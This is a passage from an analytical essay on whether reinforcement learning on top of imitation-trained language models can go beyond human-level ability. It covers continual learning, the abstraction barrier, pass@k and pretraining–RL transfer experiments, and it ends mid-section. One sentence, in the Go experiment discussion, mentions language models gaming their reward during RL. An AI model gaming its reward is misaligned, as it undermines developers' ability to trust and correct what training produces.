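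Byrnes said he didn't particularly disagree. The scheme changes the model's weights as it runs, and the changes come from the search rather than a teacher, so he counts it as continual learning by means other than imitation.

A stronger challenge to his position is that a model can learn without changing its weights. Language models already do some in-context learning, which means picking up facts and patterns from the text in their context. A model stores activations for every earlier token and uses them when it processes later ones. If it wrote itself a good explanation of a new concept, the stored activations for that explanation could have much of the effect that changing the weights would have.

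Byrnes objects to such notes because he thinks a model with unchanged weights can't follow an unfamiliar topic. His argument relies on the order of a transformer's layers. Information moves from early layers to later ones, so a conclusion that forms in a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. He imagines a model that was trained on no linear algebra and is then given a shelf of linear algebra textbooks. Each sentence in the books connects one unfamiliar concept with another. The model has to make sense of all this again for every new token, within a limited number of layers, and he predicts that it would never get far enough to build on the subject. A student with the same books would also be lost at first, but after some weeks she would understand the sentences because her brain had changed.

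Byrnes's critics think he underestimates what a model can do with a chain of reasoning. One of them said that ten years ago, the same argument would have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of an expert programmer's work, including getting to know an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this takes hardly any learning for a model that has read at least two billion lines of code, about a century of nonstop reading for a person, because it can combine things it already knows. The distinction between learning and combining is fair, but it is also a large concession. If most jobs consist of combining things that somebody has already written down, an imitator could do most jobs without being able to learn as people do.

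Experiments could help here, but the existing ones settle little. In algorithm distillation, researchers train transformers on records of RL agents getting better at a task, hoping that the transformers will learn how to improve. Byrnes looked at several of these papers and found no case of a transformer clearly outperforming the best play in its training records. Learning an agent's tricks faster than the agent found them isn't evidence that a transformer has learned how to improve, because a person who watches a friend beat a video game can also pick up the friend's tricks faster. Byrnes suggests ending the records well before the agent stops improving, then checking whether the transformer keeps improving past that point.

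One small result supports the other side. A reader of Byrnes's post trained a small recurrent network to copy a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and the network kept learning successfully up to round 100. The network only has to track how often it has played each machine and how much each has paid, and its activations can easily hold that information. The result shows that a network can imitate a simple learning process, but it gives little evidence about whether one can imitate learning that changes billions of connections.

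The opposing view that best fits current practice is that a model's weights can't stay frozen, but only small changes are needed. Byrnes's opponent over the AlphaZero test had long argued that in-context learning wouldn't be enough. He still thinks so, but he found that this view had made his predictions about AI worse. He now leans weakly toward betting that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on the results of its own reasoning, will be enough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that methods for updating a model's weights as it works may be closer than most people assume.

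Genewein and colleagues describe a slower version that needs no new method. AI systems produce proofs, software, notes and papers, which later systems can look up while they work and developers can use to train the next generation. Learning then accumulates across successive models, even though no single model learns from its own work. Some people call this continual learning in a broad sense.

Byrnes doubts that language models in a closed loop could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, but he says his argument about imitation doesn't depend on this. So the two sides are fairly close on imitation itself, and disagree mainly about how hard it will be to add what imitation leaves out.

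### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related limit they call the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mostly from human writing, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models become very good at recombining these concepts, but they may have no way to form new ones from raw observation. In the strongest version of Lerchner's hypothesis, computation can't discover any new basic concept without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality.

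They illustrate the barrier with a model trained on as many tokens as a modern one, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. It would know nothing of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could derive general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. On this view, AI's rapid mastery of benchmarks is weak evidence of what comes next, because the benchmarks test knowledge that people had already worked out and could check.

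The example is weaker evidence for the barrier than it sounds, because no person in 1680 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In between, thousands of people built better instruments, made new observations and developed new mathematics. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Newton's law of gravity. Kepler's laws were already in print, so that step required a new concept but not necessarily new data. Failure there would be much stronger evidence for the barrier.

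Genewein and colleagues don't think the barrier rules out superintelligence, even if it holds for each individual model, because large groups of models might still get there. Models could also learn by interacting with the world, through RL or some new method, and so get their concepts from the same source people did. Genewein and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test selects the best, as examples of AI finding solutions outside its training distribution. The recent AI proofs of open problems also suggest that AI can do this, but the systems that produced them were trained with RL as well as imitation, and a system can prove a hard theorem without inventing a new basic concept.

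Getting past the barrier might be slow. A new concept in physics or biology is useful only if it predicts what really happens, and checking that takes physical experiments. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. Chemical reactions take time and heavy objects can move only so fast, however quickly an AI thinks. If superintelligence requires new concepts of this kind, AI progress could slow to the pace of laboratory science. That would lengthen the human-level period for a reason mostly unrelated to how well RL builds on imitation.

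### Limits of imitation and limits of fixed weights

Some of these limits come from learning from a demonstrator. Imitation provides no training signal to correct a mistake that nearly all the demonstrators make. A chess model trained this way also can't learn which moves beat a grandmaster if its training data includes no play above grandmaster level.

Genewein and colleagues mention another such limit, which they call self-delusion. It arises because people act on things they don't write down. Suppose a doctor writes "start penicillin" in her notes whenever a certain test comes back positive, but doesn't record the test. A model trained on her notes learns that patients who get penicillin have the infection. When the model writes the notes itself, it may write "start penicillin" and then treat those words as evidence of a positive test, even if there was no test. Hidden knowledge of this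 kind makes the text in Yudkowsky's examples hard to predict, and it leads a model that has to act for itself to assume facts it has no evidence for.

Reward can help with all three, because it comes from something other than the demonstrator. A program that checks answers will mark down a common mistake, a game against a strong opponent will expose a losing move, and a model that acts on an imaginary test result will get worse outcomes.

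Byrnes's limit is of a different kind, because it would apply to any transformer with fixed weights, whether imitation or RL set them. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, works in steps that each depend on the one before. A commenter on his post pointed out that in a single pass, a transformer with 100 layers can imitate at most on the order of 100 such steps, however long its context is. Writing out its reasoning gives the model more steps, so his critics expect that to help. Byrnes thinks it won't help enough, and he extends his claim to models trained with RL on checkable tasks.

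The abstraction barrier falls partly under each heading. Learning only from human concepts is a limit of imitation, and RL in a rich enough environment might remove it. Keeping a new concept and building on it for years is difficult for any model whose weights can't change. Having to test ideas against the physical world would slow every learner, including people.

For premise 2, this means that imitation can plausibly match or surpass an ordinary person at jobs that draw on what people have already written down, but it probably falls short at jobs that require becoming an expert in something new. If Byrnes is right, RL that ends before a model's release could correct an imitator's mistakes and make it superhuman at particular tasks, but still leave it unable to keep getting better at its job over a year.

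## What it means for a capability to transfer

Premise 3 is that RL starting from an imitator won't supply the missing ingredients of general intelligence. Whether this is true depends partly on how much of what a model learned by imitation transfers to RL. Transfer can mean at least four benefits, and a model can get one without the others.

| Benefit | What imitation does for RL | How to test for it |
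| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Makes it possible to earn any reward at all | Start RL from models with more and less imitation training, and see which ones ever earn a reward |
| Speed | Cuts the number of attempts RL needs | Count the attempts each model needs to reach the same score |
| Ceiling | Raises the level at which RL stops improving the model | Train each model until its score stops rising, then compare the scores |
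| Spread | Carries skill from rewarded tasks to unrewarded ones | Reward only some tasks, and see how much each model improves on the others |

Kosoy's plateau is mainly a claim about the ceiling. An imitator could earn rewards easily, learn from them quickly and still level off near human ability. Slow learning could lengthen the human-level period even if the model never leveled off. If the gains spread poorly, the AI would be far above people at mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but near them at most other things, which would make it too narrow to count as superintelligence.

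### Finding the first reward

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $q$, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability

$$p = q^n$$

On a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek uses, learns only from batches in which some attempts do better than others. With 16 attempts per batch, the 90% model has at least one success in about 87% of its batches, but the 50% model has one in only about one batch in 65,000, so nearly all the computing power spent on it would be wasted.

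Imitation can fix this without teaching the whole task. If it raises the success rate per step from 50% to 70% on a 20-step task, full successes become more than 800 times as common, at about one attempt in 1,250.

The formula is too pessimistic when a model can notice a mistake and go back. It also assumes that the model gets no credit until the end. If a grader checked every step, the 50% model would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes such step-level rewards as a denser signal than a single reward for the outcome.

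*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and every question has one correct answer. The number of attempts RL needs is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the base model gives the correct answer. If the base model does no better than guessing, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, and in the worst case no other RL algorithm avoids this. With a reward for every token, the number grows only in proportion to the length. But such rewards require grading unfinished work, which is much harder for a research project than for an arithmetic problem.

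On easy tasks, a small amount of imitation learning can be enough for RL to work. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 50 billion tokens and tried RL on copies saved along the way. RL on the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens raised its score on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%, although some repeats of these early runs showed no improvement.

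RL worked less well on competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining made the gains from RL much larger, while a model four times the size gained no more from RL than the original did. How far the gains from RL transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the pretraining data includes material close to the task. That is a problem for tasks nobody has written about, which probably include much of what a superintelligence would have to do.

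### Learning faster and getting further

The best evidence on speed comes from chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes 36 combinations of pretraining on human games and RL on chess puzzles, with brief fine-tuning in between. Models that had seen more human games improved more with each tenfold increase in RL computing power. Models that predicted human moves better also solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between move prediction and puzzle solving rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL went on, so RL did not remove the advantage of a better start. A language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

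These results are weaker evidence about the ceiling, because most of the runs ended while scores were still rising. A model that is behind after a fixed amount of RL might catch up later. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to give a usable estimate of where their scores would level off. Among those models, better predictors of human moves also had higher estimated ceilings.

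The kind of imitation may matter as well as the amount. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) compares agents that shop on a simulated website, do household tasks in a text world and answer questions by searching. Some began RL as plain imitators of expert demonstrations, while others had first learned from the results of their own actions, without any reward. After the same RL training, the plain imitators rarely caught up and never overtook the others, though the gap narrowed in some tasks.

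RL can also stall because of a flaw in its algorithm, even when imitation has produced a model that already gives the best answers fairly often. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure a model's coverage, which is the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best possible answer. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six. Basic RL then makes the best answer exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises at every step. In this simple setting, RL reinforces each answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so a common, fairly good answer can crowd out a rare, perfect one. RL eventually recovers, but it can take exponentially many steps.

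A penalty for straying from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve also lets it lose the best answer. Huang and colleagues fix this by repeatedly resetting the penalty, so that it measures distance from the latest version of the model instead of the original. Each stage of training then changes the model only a little, but the changes can add up to a large one. This result is a worst case in a toy problem, but it weakens the inference from a stall to premise 3. If RL on a good imitator levels off, a small change to the algorithm may be enough to fix it.

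### More reliable or newly able

Even when RL clearly raises a model's score, it may not have given the model a new ability. Researchers try to tell the difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@100 of about 63%. If RL then raises the model's success rate on a single attempt to 90%, the training may only have made the model reliable at something it could already do.

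Reliability can still matter a great deal. A 1% success rate is almost useless if nobody can tell which of the 100 attempts is correct. Reliability on single steps also compounds over long tasks. The LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper: Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity* gives the example of a task with 20 steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If RL raised that chance to 99%, the chance of completing the whole task would rise from one in a million to 82%. A skeptic in the discussion replies that this still leaves a ceiling, though a much higher one, because RL would only be combining steps that the base model sometimes got right.

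A high pass@k doesn't always mean that the model could solve the problem without guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing has a pass@1,000 of 63%. RL can also lower pass@k at large $k$ by making a model's attempts more alike, even if its best reasoning has improved.

The distinction between reliability and ability stops being useful when $k$ is astronomically large. A language model gives every token some probability, so it could write any text given enough attempts. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular 100-token proof once in $10^{500}$ attempts on average. Its pass@k is high if $k$ is $10^{500}$, but nobody would call that an ability to prove the theorem.

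One participant in the LessWrong discussion distinguishes the network from the algorithm it has learned. A network trained as a calculator gives some tiny probability to answering "duck" when asked for 2 + 2, but the method of addition it has learned would never produce that answer. On this view, successes at moderate $k$ come from reasoning that the learned algorithm can produce, while successes at enormous $k$ come from noise. RL could then only select among the lines of reasoning that the algorithm allows.

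The reply is that RL changes the model during training, so later attempts come from a different model. Suppose a model uses a trick once in a thousand attempts, and RL makes the trick routine. The improved model then discovers a second trick at the same rate, and so on for five rounds. The original model might have produced the final behavior once in $10^{15}$ attempts, yet RL needed only a few thousand attempts to find all five tricks. RL can build abilities this way that the original model had in no useful sense, but only if each trick earns some reward by itself.

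A sensible test compares $k$ with the number of attempts the RL run made on similar problems. If that many samples from the original model would have found the answer, RL has mostly added reliability. If finding it would have taken billions of times as many, it makes little sense to say the original model already had the ability.

### How much one reward teaches

A page of 500 words is roughly 700 tokens. At the 3 bits per token that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates for most of pretraining, the page carries about 2,000 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict on an attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ carries, on average,

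$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Below a success rate of 50%, the figure shrinks toward zero, because another failure is no surprise.

| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Verdicts that carry as much as one page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 25,000 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | About 94 million |

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *bits per sample* that this comparison matters most early in learning. He reasons from scaling laws that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing power. Most of the computing power needed to go from one in 100,000 to near certainty is therefore used while RL gets almost no information from each attempt. Imitation gets the most information when the success rate is lowest, because a demonstration supplies an answer that the model would hardly ever have found.

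Some skills therefore take a great deal of compute to learn from reward alone. Suppose a model succeeds once in a million attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. It would generate 10 billion tokens for every success. Getting one success on each of about 3,300 such skills would take as many tokens as all of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining. A few good demonstrations might raise the success rate enough for RL to improve it further.

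But a network doesn't learn something new from every bit on a page. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that different tokens can move the network's parameters in nearly the same direction, so counting tokens can greatly overstate the useful signal.

RL works much better than the bit count suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that RL often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. It attributes this to the fact that RL's few bits are all about success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining are about something else. As evidence, it notes that RL beats repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning gets a signal from every token.

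On this account, RL takes little compute when the imitator can already almost perform the skill, but is hopeless when the imitator is nowhere near it, as with learning a language from scratch. According to the essay, this is why mid-training has become so important.

The computing power needed for RL may still grow quickly. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that using about 10,000 times as much computing power for RL training yields the same gain as letting a model use 100 times as much when answering. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

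### Whether skill spreads to unrewarded tasks

The Oxford Martin essay suggests that RL's shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. DeepMind's early RL agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made an agent worse at learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, gave each larger model in the GPT series abilities that its developers hadn't aimed for, because internet text covers thousands of subjects at once. The essay predicts fewer such surprises as developers rely more on RL.

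The experiments by Bansal and colleagues fit this prediction, although they are small. RL on mathematics left the model's scores on six general tests outside mathematics essentially unchanged, while fine-tuning on written solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. So the skill RL added didn't transfer to these tests. Much larger models trained on many kinds of task could behave differently.

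Patel suggests that capabilities may transfer poorly partly because a successful attempt gets the same reward whether it used a general method or matched the problem to a familiar pattern. If pattern matching is more common among the successful attempts, RL will strengthen it. A model might then become excellent at programming contests and still leave obvious bugs in a large program.

### The case for starting with reward

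Some researchers think imitation can make later RL worse. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that predicting human text teaches a model surface patterns that RL can't easily undo. For example, a model that has seen many sums with answers but no working may memorize the answers or learn tricks that fail on larger numbers. They propose starting with RL on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, where random attempts can sometimes succeed, and introducing natural language later.

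Their first test uses programming languages that are rare in training data. In Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, OpenAI's o1 printed two-letter words correctly about 65% of the time and sorted five elements about 1% of the time, even with the language's rules in the prompt. GPT-4o, which had not had o1's extensive RL for reasoning, scored 13% and 0%. Skill in familiar languages therefore transferred badly. But o1 was also trained by imitation before RL, and its lead over GPT-4o suggests that RL can weaken the habits a model learns from imitation.

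Later results show how much this test depends on the tools a model has. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 problems, all of which the best of them could solve in Python. No model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any of five obscure languages, including Brainfuck. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then let models edit files and run their code any number of times. With these tools, GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the Brainfuck problems, up from at most about 6%.

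The model mostly solved the Brainfuck problems by writing Python programs that generated the code. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, its score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, so it was much weaker when it had to write Brainfuck directly. Using a language it knew well to solve problems in one it barely knew is still a useful form of transfer, and it counts against the idea that imitation limits a model to familiar domains. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the skill came from imitation and how much from RL.

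Han and colleagues also ran an experiment on a 9×9 Go board instead of the usual 19×19. One program learned only from reward. Others first imitated the games of 100 top players, then trained with RL under a penalty for straying from that imitation. The reward-only program won 66% of its games against the imitator with a light penalty and 92% against the one with a heavy penalty, so much of the harm came from the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same level of play, but they argue that language models need a penalty of this kind to keep them from gaming the reward. The resets that Huang and colleagues propose might be a way around that need.

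A third experiment used a small language model and multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles.

| Training | Score on training questions | Score on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 88% | 89% |
| Pretraining, then RL | 94% | 93% |
| Pretraining, imitation of correct answers, then RL | 100% | 80% |

The fine-tuned model had learned to give answers without working, so RL had no reasoning to strengthen. This is good evidence that a narrow kind of imitation can spoil later RL, and Bansal and colleagues likewise found that RL explored more when it came straight after pretraining. But the best model in the experiment had also learned by imitation during pretraining. The results are a reason to show models worked reasoning or to skip a round of fine-tuning, but they provide little evidence about whether to give up learning from human text.

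Starting RL from scratch would also bring back the problem of reach, since random sampling would almost never produce a useful answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular two-token sequence comes up on average once in ten billion random tries, and a useful answer is much longer. Han and colleagues call RL from scratch in natural language infeasible for this reason, and they acknowledge that reasoning learned on artificial tasks might not carry over to language. Their best precedent is AlphaZero, which surpassed a predecessor that had started from human games. But random play in Go always ends with a winner, so AlphaZero had a signal to learn from at the start.

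Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, objects to imitation more broadly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that AI agents should learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned will be only an approximation that needs constant correction. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake." Their view also conflicts with the plan proposed by Han and colleagues, which starts with artificial tasks.

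Sutton estimates that language models cover roughly a quarter of intelligence. If he is right, premise 3 may hold, but premise 2 is doubtful, because a quarter of intelligence is probably not enough for AI to come near the human level.

Imitation can still be a good place to start, even if a model needs to keep learning. People pick up a simple video game in minutes because they already know how to see and act, while an RL agent starting from nothing may need millions of hours of play. A model could get its general knowledge from human text and then keep learning from the results of its actions. Sutton's argument is a serious objection to models that stop learning when training ends, but a much weaker objection to using imitation to earn the first rewards.

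## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model

Researchers can test part of premise 3 directly. They take a language model trained by imitation, train a copy of it with RL, and check whether the copy solves problems that the original can't. In 2025, two groups did this and reached opposite conclusions.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Tsinghua University paper that the LessWrong participants were discussing, compared open models before and after RLVR. The mathematics tests used three Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. Each model attempted six sets of problems, from grade-school arithmetic to the AIME, a hard American high-school competition, with up to hundreds of tries per problem.

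The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every problem set when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. The pattern was the same for writing code and for problems about images.

RL can raise a model's score while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only the first. Yue and colleagues found that as RL training went on, scores on single attempts rose while the share of problems solved within 256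 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses. This is not a serious worry for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by accident. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. In the grade-school set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Most of the successes were therefore not lucky guesses, although the AIME sample is tiny.

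They also found that the RL-trained models' solutions were already among those the base models tended to write. They concluded that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger model's solutions, did let a model solve problems that its base could not. They left open whether RL could do the same with longer training or with practice over many turns in an interactive environment.

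A month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), reporting that prolonged RL expands what a language model can solve. Their study differed from the Tsinghua one in training length and tasks. Some of their strongest evidence came from synthetic reasoning puzzles that base models did badly on, rather than from school mathematics. It was hard to tell which difference mattered, because neither group controlled its base models' training data. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries may have seen a thousand similar problems in that data, or none.

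### An experiment with known training data

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty by training their own models from scratch. The models were very small, with 100 million parameters, and were trained only on arithmetic word problems generated by a program.

Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another. For example, a zoo might have 2 elephants, three times as many lions as elephants, and 4 more monkeys than elephants and lions together. Finding the number of monkeys takes three operations: 2 × 3 = 6, 2 + 6 = 8 and 8 + 4 = 12. The program could produce problems with any number of operations and set the same problem in a zoo, a school or a film festival. A solution counted as correct only if every intermediate quantity was right and came from the right earlier quantities,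 so guessing the final answer was not enough.

In the main experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained a base model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, it could solve nearly every problem in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems, using a different range of difficulty in each run.

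On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the model practiced on. This matches the Tsinghua group's finding. But when the model practiced on problems with 11 to 14 operations, its pass@128 rose both on those problems and on the ones with 15 to 20, by as much as 42 percentage points. When the practice problems came from the range the model had already mastered, or had 17 to 20 operations, the reward soon stopped rising, because the model had little left to learn from the easy problems and almost never solved the hard ones.

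Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that RL adds ability only if pretraining left room for improvement and the practice problems lie at what they call the edge of competence, where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They think this resolves the dispute. School mathematics and ordinary coding are common on the web, so a base model has already covered them, much as their model had covered problems with up to 10 operations. Synthetic puzzles are rarer in the training text and leave more room for improvement.

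This is probably a large part of the answer, but the AIME results don't fit it well. AIME problems are hard for a model with 7 billion parameters, yet the base models caught up with the RL-trained models there too. That might be because most of the Tsinghua group's mathematics models were trained on easier problems. However, the group also tested two models that had done especially well on the AIME after RL, and the base models overtook those too when given enough attempts.

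It is also unclear how new the added ability was. Small gains in reliability on each step compound over a long problem, raising both pass@1 and pass@128. If RL raised a model's success rate per operation from 70% to 90%, its pass@128 on an 18-operation problem would rise from about 19% to almost 100%, even if the model had learned no new operation or way of planning. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the discovery of a better method.

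This may not matter much for premise 3. Longer problems are harder for people mainly because they give people more chances to make a mistake. An AI that could follow a 10,000-step argument without an error would be superhuman at some kinds of work, even if every step were ordinary.

### A small gain from RL can be a good sign

In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the share of harder problems, those with up to 10 operations, in the pretraining data. They always used problems with 11 to 14 operations for RL. When that share was 20%, RL added more than 22 percentage points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. When the share was larger, RL added less, but the model performed better after RL.

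A small gain from RL can therefore mean that imitation had already produced most of the model's ability, so it is not by itself evidence of poor transfer. Judging whether AI will level off requires looking at how good the finished system is, as well as how much RL improved it. The Tsinghua group's result is about the improvement. It would imply a low ceiling for the finished system only if the base models had a narrow range, and their range was wide.

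### How much exposure a skill needs

RL can't improve a skill that the model never uses. To find out how much imitation is enough, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models almost entirely on arithmetic problems set in a zoo, with 2 to 20 operations, and added a small share of problems set in a school. The two settings use the same arithmetic but different vocabulary. The researchers then trained the models with RL and tested them on school problems.

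| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, or 0.1%, with two operations only | 50% | RL fails |
| 1%, with two operations only | 50% | RL succeeds, even with 20 operations |
| 1%, with two operations only | At most 1% | Little improvement |
| 1%, with two operations only | 10% | pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial improvement |

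The first two rows show the paper's main result. A model pretrained on no school problems except the simplest could learn to solve the hardest ones through RL if the simple ones made up about 1% of its pretraining data, but not if they made up about 0.1%.

In the last row, the model improved even though school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining and none of RL, so 1% is not a general threshold. The pretraining examples in that case covered the full range of difficulty, and a few such examples can apparently help as much as a larger number of simple ones. In every case, the model had already learned long chains of reasoning from the zoo problems, so it mainly needed the vocabulary of schools.

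These results are encouraging for the kind of transfer that the previous section called reach. Imitation has to supply the basic pieces of a skill, but RL can combine them into something the model has never seen whole. RL still has a hard limit, because it made no progress when the model had no exposure at all.

How this applies to a frontier model depends on whether the share of the data matters or the amount. In the experiment, 1% of pretraining was 100 million tokens, about as much text as 700 books. Most academic subjects have at least that much written about them. But 1% of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining would be 330 billion tokens, which is more than most subjects could supply. The experiment used only one size of pretraining run, so it doesn't show which one matters. If it's the amount, existing text already contains the pieces of nearly every skill that people have written about at length,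 but none for a field that nobody has started yet.

### Putting known skills together

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can combine skills, using a task built from artificial functions. Suppose one function reverses a word and another doubles its first letter. A model that can do each separately may still fail to do one after the other. According to Zhang, Neubig and Yue, the models that Yuan and colleagues trained with RL could handle combinations that were not in their training and that the base model could not handle.

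Zhang, Neubig and Yue looked for something similar in their own models by comparing the structures of correct solutions to school problems with those in the zoo problems. On problems with up to 10 operations, the models mostly reused structures from the zoo problems. On longer ones, the solutions more often had new structures, especially if the model had seen enough school problems in pretraining.

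Steven Byrnes could accept all of this. He argues that language models can combine things they already know but can't keep building up new knowledge over months, and these experiments tested only combination. But the experiments do weaken the idea that a system limited to combining must stay near the human level. A Lean proof, even one that nobody has found yet, is a combination of steps from a fairly small permitted set. Such a system is limited by how well it chooses among an enormous number of possible combinations, and RL trains this ability.

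### Formatting, prompting and the first hours of practice

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 examined what changes in a model during RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied one sparse autoencoder to 13 copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, saved at points from before RL to its 600th training step. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognize. Of 12,288 features, only about ten changed much. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to line breaks, arithmetic signs and the starts of new steps in a solution, and had little to do with the content of the problem.

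Du, Tang and colleagues then graded the answers in two ways. The strict grade counted only correct numbers inside the markers needed for the RL reward, while the lenient grade counted any correct number. RL raised the strict score from 5% to 18% but the lenient score only from 28% to 31%. In this run, the model mainly learned to put its answers inside the markers. Strengthening the same features in the original model, without RL, raised the strict score to 19%.

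They also collected 29 grade-school problems on which a related model's most likely answer was wrong before RL and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model from before RL solved all 29, which is good evidence that RL had not created the ability to solve them. But these problems were a weak test of whether RL can create new abilities, because the model from before RL already got them right in 24% of single attempts.

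Putting worked examples in the original model's prompt provided nearly all of RL's benefit on easy problems but only about a third of it on hard ones. On grade-school problems, the examples raised the model's score from 40% to 75%, while RL raised it to 76%. On a harder set of competition problems, the examples raised the score from 36% to 45%, while RL raised it to 61%.

Longer training also changed the result. The 600-step run had seemed to reach a plateau, but Du, Tang and colleagues traced this to a learning rate that shrank on a fixed schedule. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the lenient score rose from 30% to 41%. The test was small, and a score of 31% had a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain still fits the ProRL finding that long training adds something that short training doesn't. About 86% of the strengthening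 of features happened in the first 50 steps, when the model was mostly learning the format, so stopping there would have suggested that RL teaches almost nothing else.

Some features the RL-trained model used for arithmetic were harder to transfer to the original model. Removing one small group of them cut the RL-trained model's lenient score on grade-school problems from 36% to 24%, while its scores on logic and general knowledge hardly changed. Adding the same features to the original model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The RL-trained model kept these features active throughout a solution, whereas in the original model they faded as it wrote. RL seems to have taught the model to keep a computation going, which a fixed adjustment to the original model's activity can't reproduce.

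### A few hundred choices in a long solution

The other study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used 120 harder problems, taken from four years of the AIME. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 10% of them on a single attempt before RL and 19.3% after it. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed.

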